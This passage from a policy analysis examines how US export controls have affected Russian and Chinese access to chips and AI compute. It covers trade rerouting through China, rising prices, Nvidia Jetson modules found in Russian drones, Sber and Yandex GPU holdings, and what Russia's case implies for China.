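Critics answer that the PLA benefits even when it buys nothing from Nvidia. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in January 2026 that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that the gap in compute was "substantial, largely due to U.S. export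 controls" (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*). That finding concerns China's computing power as a whole. Nobody has publicly identified a Chinese weapon that arrived late or works less well because of the controls.

### The ban on chips for Russia

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS imposed a much broader ban on Russia than it has ever applied to China. Exporters needed a licence for nearly all controlled electronics, including ordinary processors, and BIS would refuse most applications. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to the whole country. More than 30 allied governments adopted similar controls. From June 2022, Taiwan restricted chips with a clock speed above 25 megahertz, a speed personal computers passed around 1990.

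The ban also cut off Russia's chip designers. The companies that designed the Elbrus and Baikal processors had, like Huawei, relied on TSMC to make their newer chips. Russia's own factories could not replace TSMC because they were about 15 years behind it.

Investigators soon found that Russian missiles and drones still contained Western parts, many of them cheap and widely sold. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain drew up a common list of high-priority goods based on what Ukraine recovered from the battlefield. By 2024 the list had 50 customs codes, with integrated circuits in the top tier. Customs codes are easy to check at a border, but the same code can cover chips used in washing machines and chips used in missiles.

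Trade moved to other routes, mainly through China and Hong Kong. US officials said in 2024 that about 90% of Russia's microelectronics imports in 2023 had come from China. Traders in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates supplied some of the rest. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the invasion.

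Russia got less for its money, though. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other customers. If all of Russia's suppliers had raised prices that much by 2023, a 10% fall in spending would mean that Russia bought about half as much (0.90 ÷ 1.87 = 0.48). The two studies cover different goods and years, so this is only a rough guide. Ball bearings are a more direct example, since the value of China's sales to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%.

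Higher chip prices did not stop Russian weapons production. Russia made about 420 Kh-101 cruise missiles in 2023, up from 56 in 2021, according to the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. Chips are such a small part of a missile's cost that doubling their price hardly changes the total.

### Western modules in drones and missiles

The same trade supplies AI hardware for Russian drones. In 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reported that Russia's Lancet attack drone contained Nvidia's Jetson TX2, a module from 2017 with a TPP of about 21. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a newer drone, the V2U, which can search for and choose targets by itself. It carries a small Chinese-made computer built around a Jetson Orin. Ukraine has also found Jetson modules in some Russian versions of the Iranian Shahed.

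Nvidia sells these modules for robots, cameras and university projects. The performance limits don't require it to get a licence to sell them in China, where other companies build them into finished computers and distributors resell them. Shipping one on to Russia breaks US law, but the sellers are hard to trace and the modules are small enough that a few thousand would fit in a van.

Ukraine jams the radio links that pilots use to steer Russian drones, but a drone with onboard AI can recognise a vehicle by itself and finish its attack after losing the signal. The drone only has to analyse images from its camera, so a faster chip would bring limited benefits. Training the recognition software takes a few graphics cards rather than a large cluster.

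Evidence on Iran and North Korea concerns ordinary electronics more than AI. Ukrainian investigators found that 40 of 52 parts from one Iranian-designed Shahed-136 drone appeared to come from American companies. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, examined a North Korean missile that Russia fired at Kharkiv in January 2024 and linked three-quarters of its identifiable foreign electronic parts to US-based companies. Some parts were made as recently as 2023. North Korea says it has tested attack drones with AI, but there is no good public evidence that either country has a large AI computing cluster.

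### Sber and Yandex

The ban looks much more effective for large models. Yandex, Russia's main search company, had three supercomputers in the world ranking in late 2021, with 3,776 A100s in all. Sber, the state-controlled bank that makes the GigaChat models, had another 792. Together those 4,568 chips are equivalent to about 1,400 H100s.

Some newer chips have reached Russia. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers there in five months, for about $300 million. If each server held eight Nvidia H100s or comparable AMD chips, that would be almost 8,900 chips, with about six times the computing power of the earlier A100s.

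Sber's models also suggest that it has more chips than it has disclosed. In November 2025 it released a model with 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active, trained on about 14 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training it took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek's V3 a year earlier. The 792 A100s that Sber has disclosed would need almost a year to train it at 40% of their peak speed.

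Russia's known computing power for AI is only about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of the 1.82 million in China at the end of 2025. Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest Western hardware for Russia to replace. Some Russian developers avoid the problem by starting from Chinese models, as T-Bank did when it built its T-pro model on Alibaba's Qwen.

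### What Russia's experience implies for China

The ban kept Russia from catching up in compute, but it is only part of the reason for the shortage. Russia was already far behind in January 2022, a month before the invasion, when Meta had 6,080 A100s in a single new cluster, more than Yandex's and Sber's listed machines had put together. Russia's economy is also only about a ninth the size of China's, many of its engineers left after the invasion, and its AI companies have few customers abroad.

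China is also harder to cut off from chips than Russia. Russia imports almost all its advanced chips, while Huawei's output in 2026 alone is nearly 90 times the known Russian total, measured in H100e. China can make the small processors that drones need, and it is now Russia's main supplier of microelectronics. Banning ordinary chip exports to China, as was done with Russia, would therefore do little to stop Chinese drones and would disrupt the global electronics trade.

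China is more exposed than Russia in one respect. Russia could turn to a much larger industrial country outside the ban, but China has no such partner that makes better AI chips than its own. This matters a great deal to the companies whose models the PLA runs, but little to a PLA unit that wants two servers to run them on.
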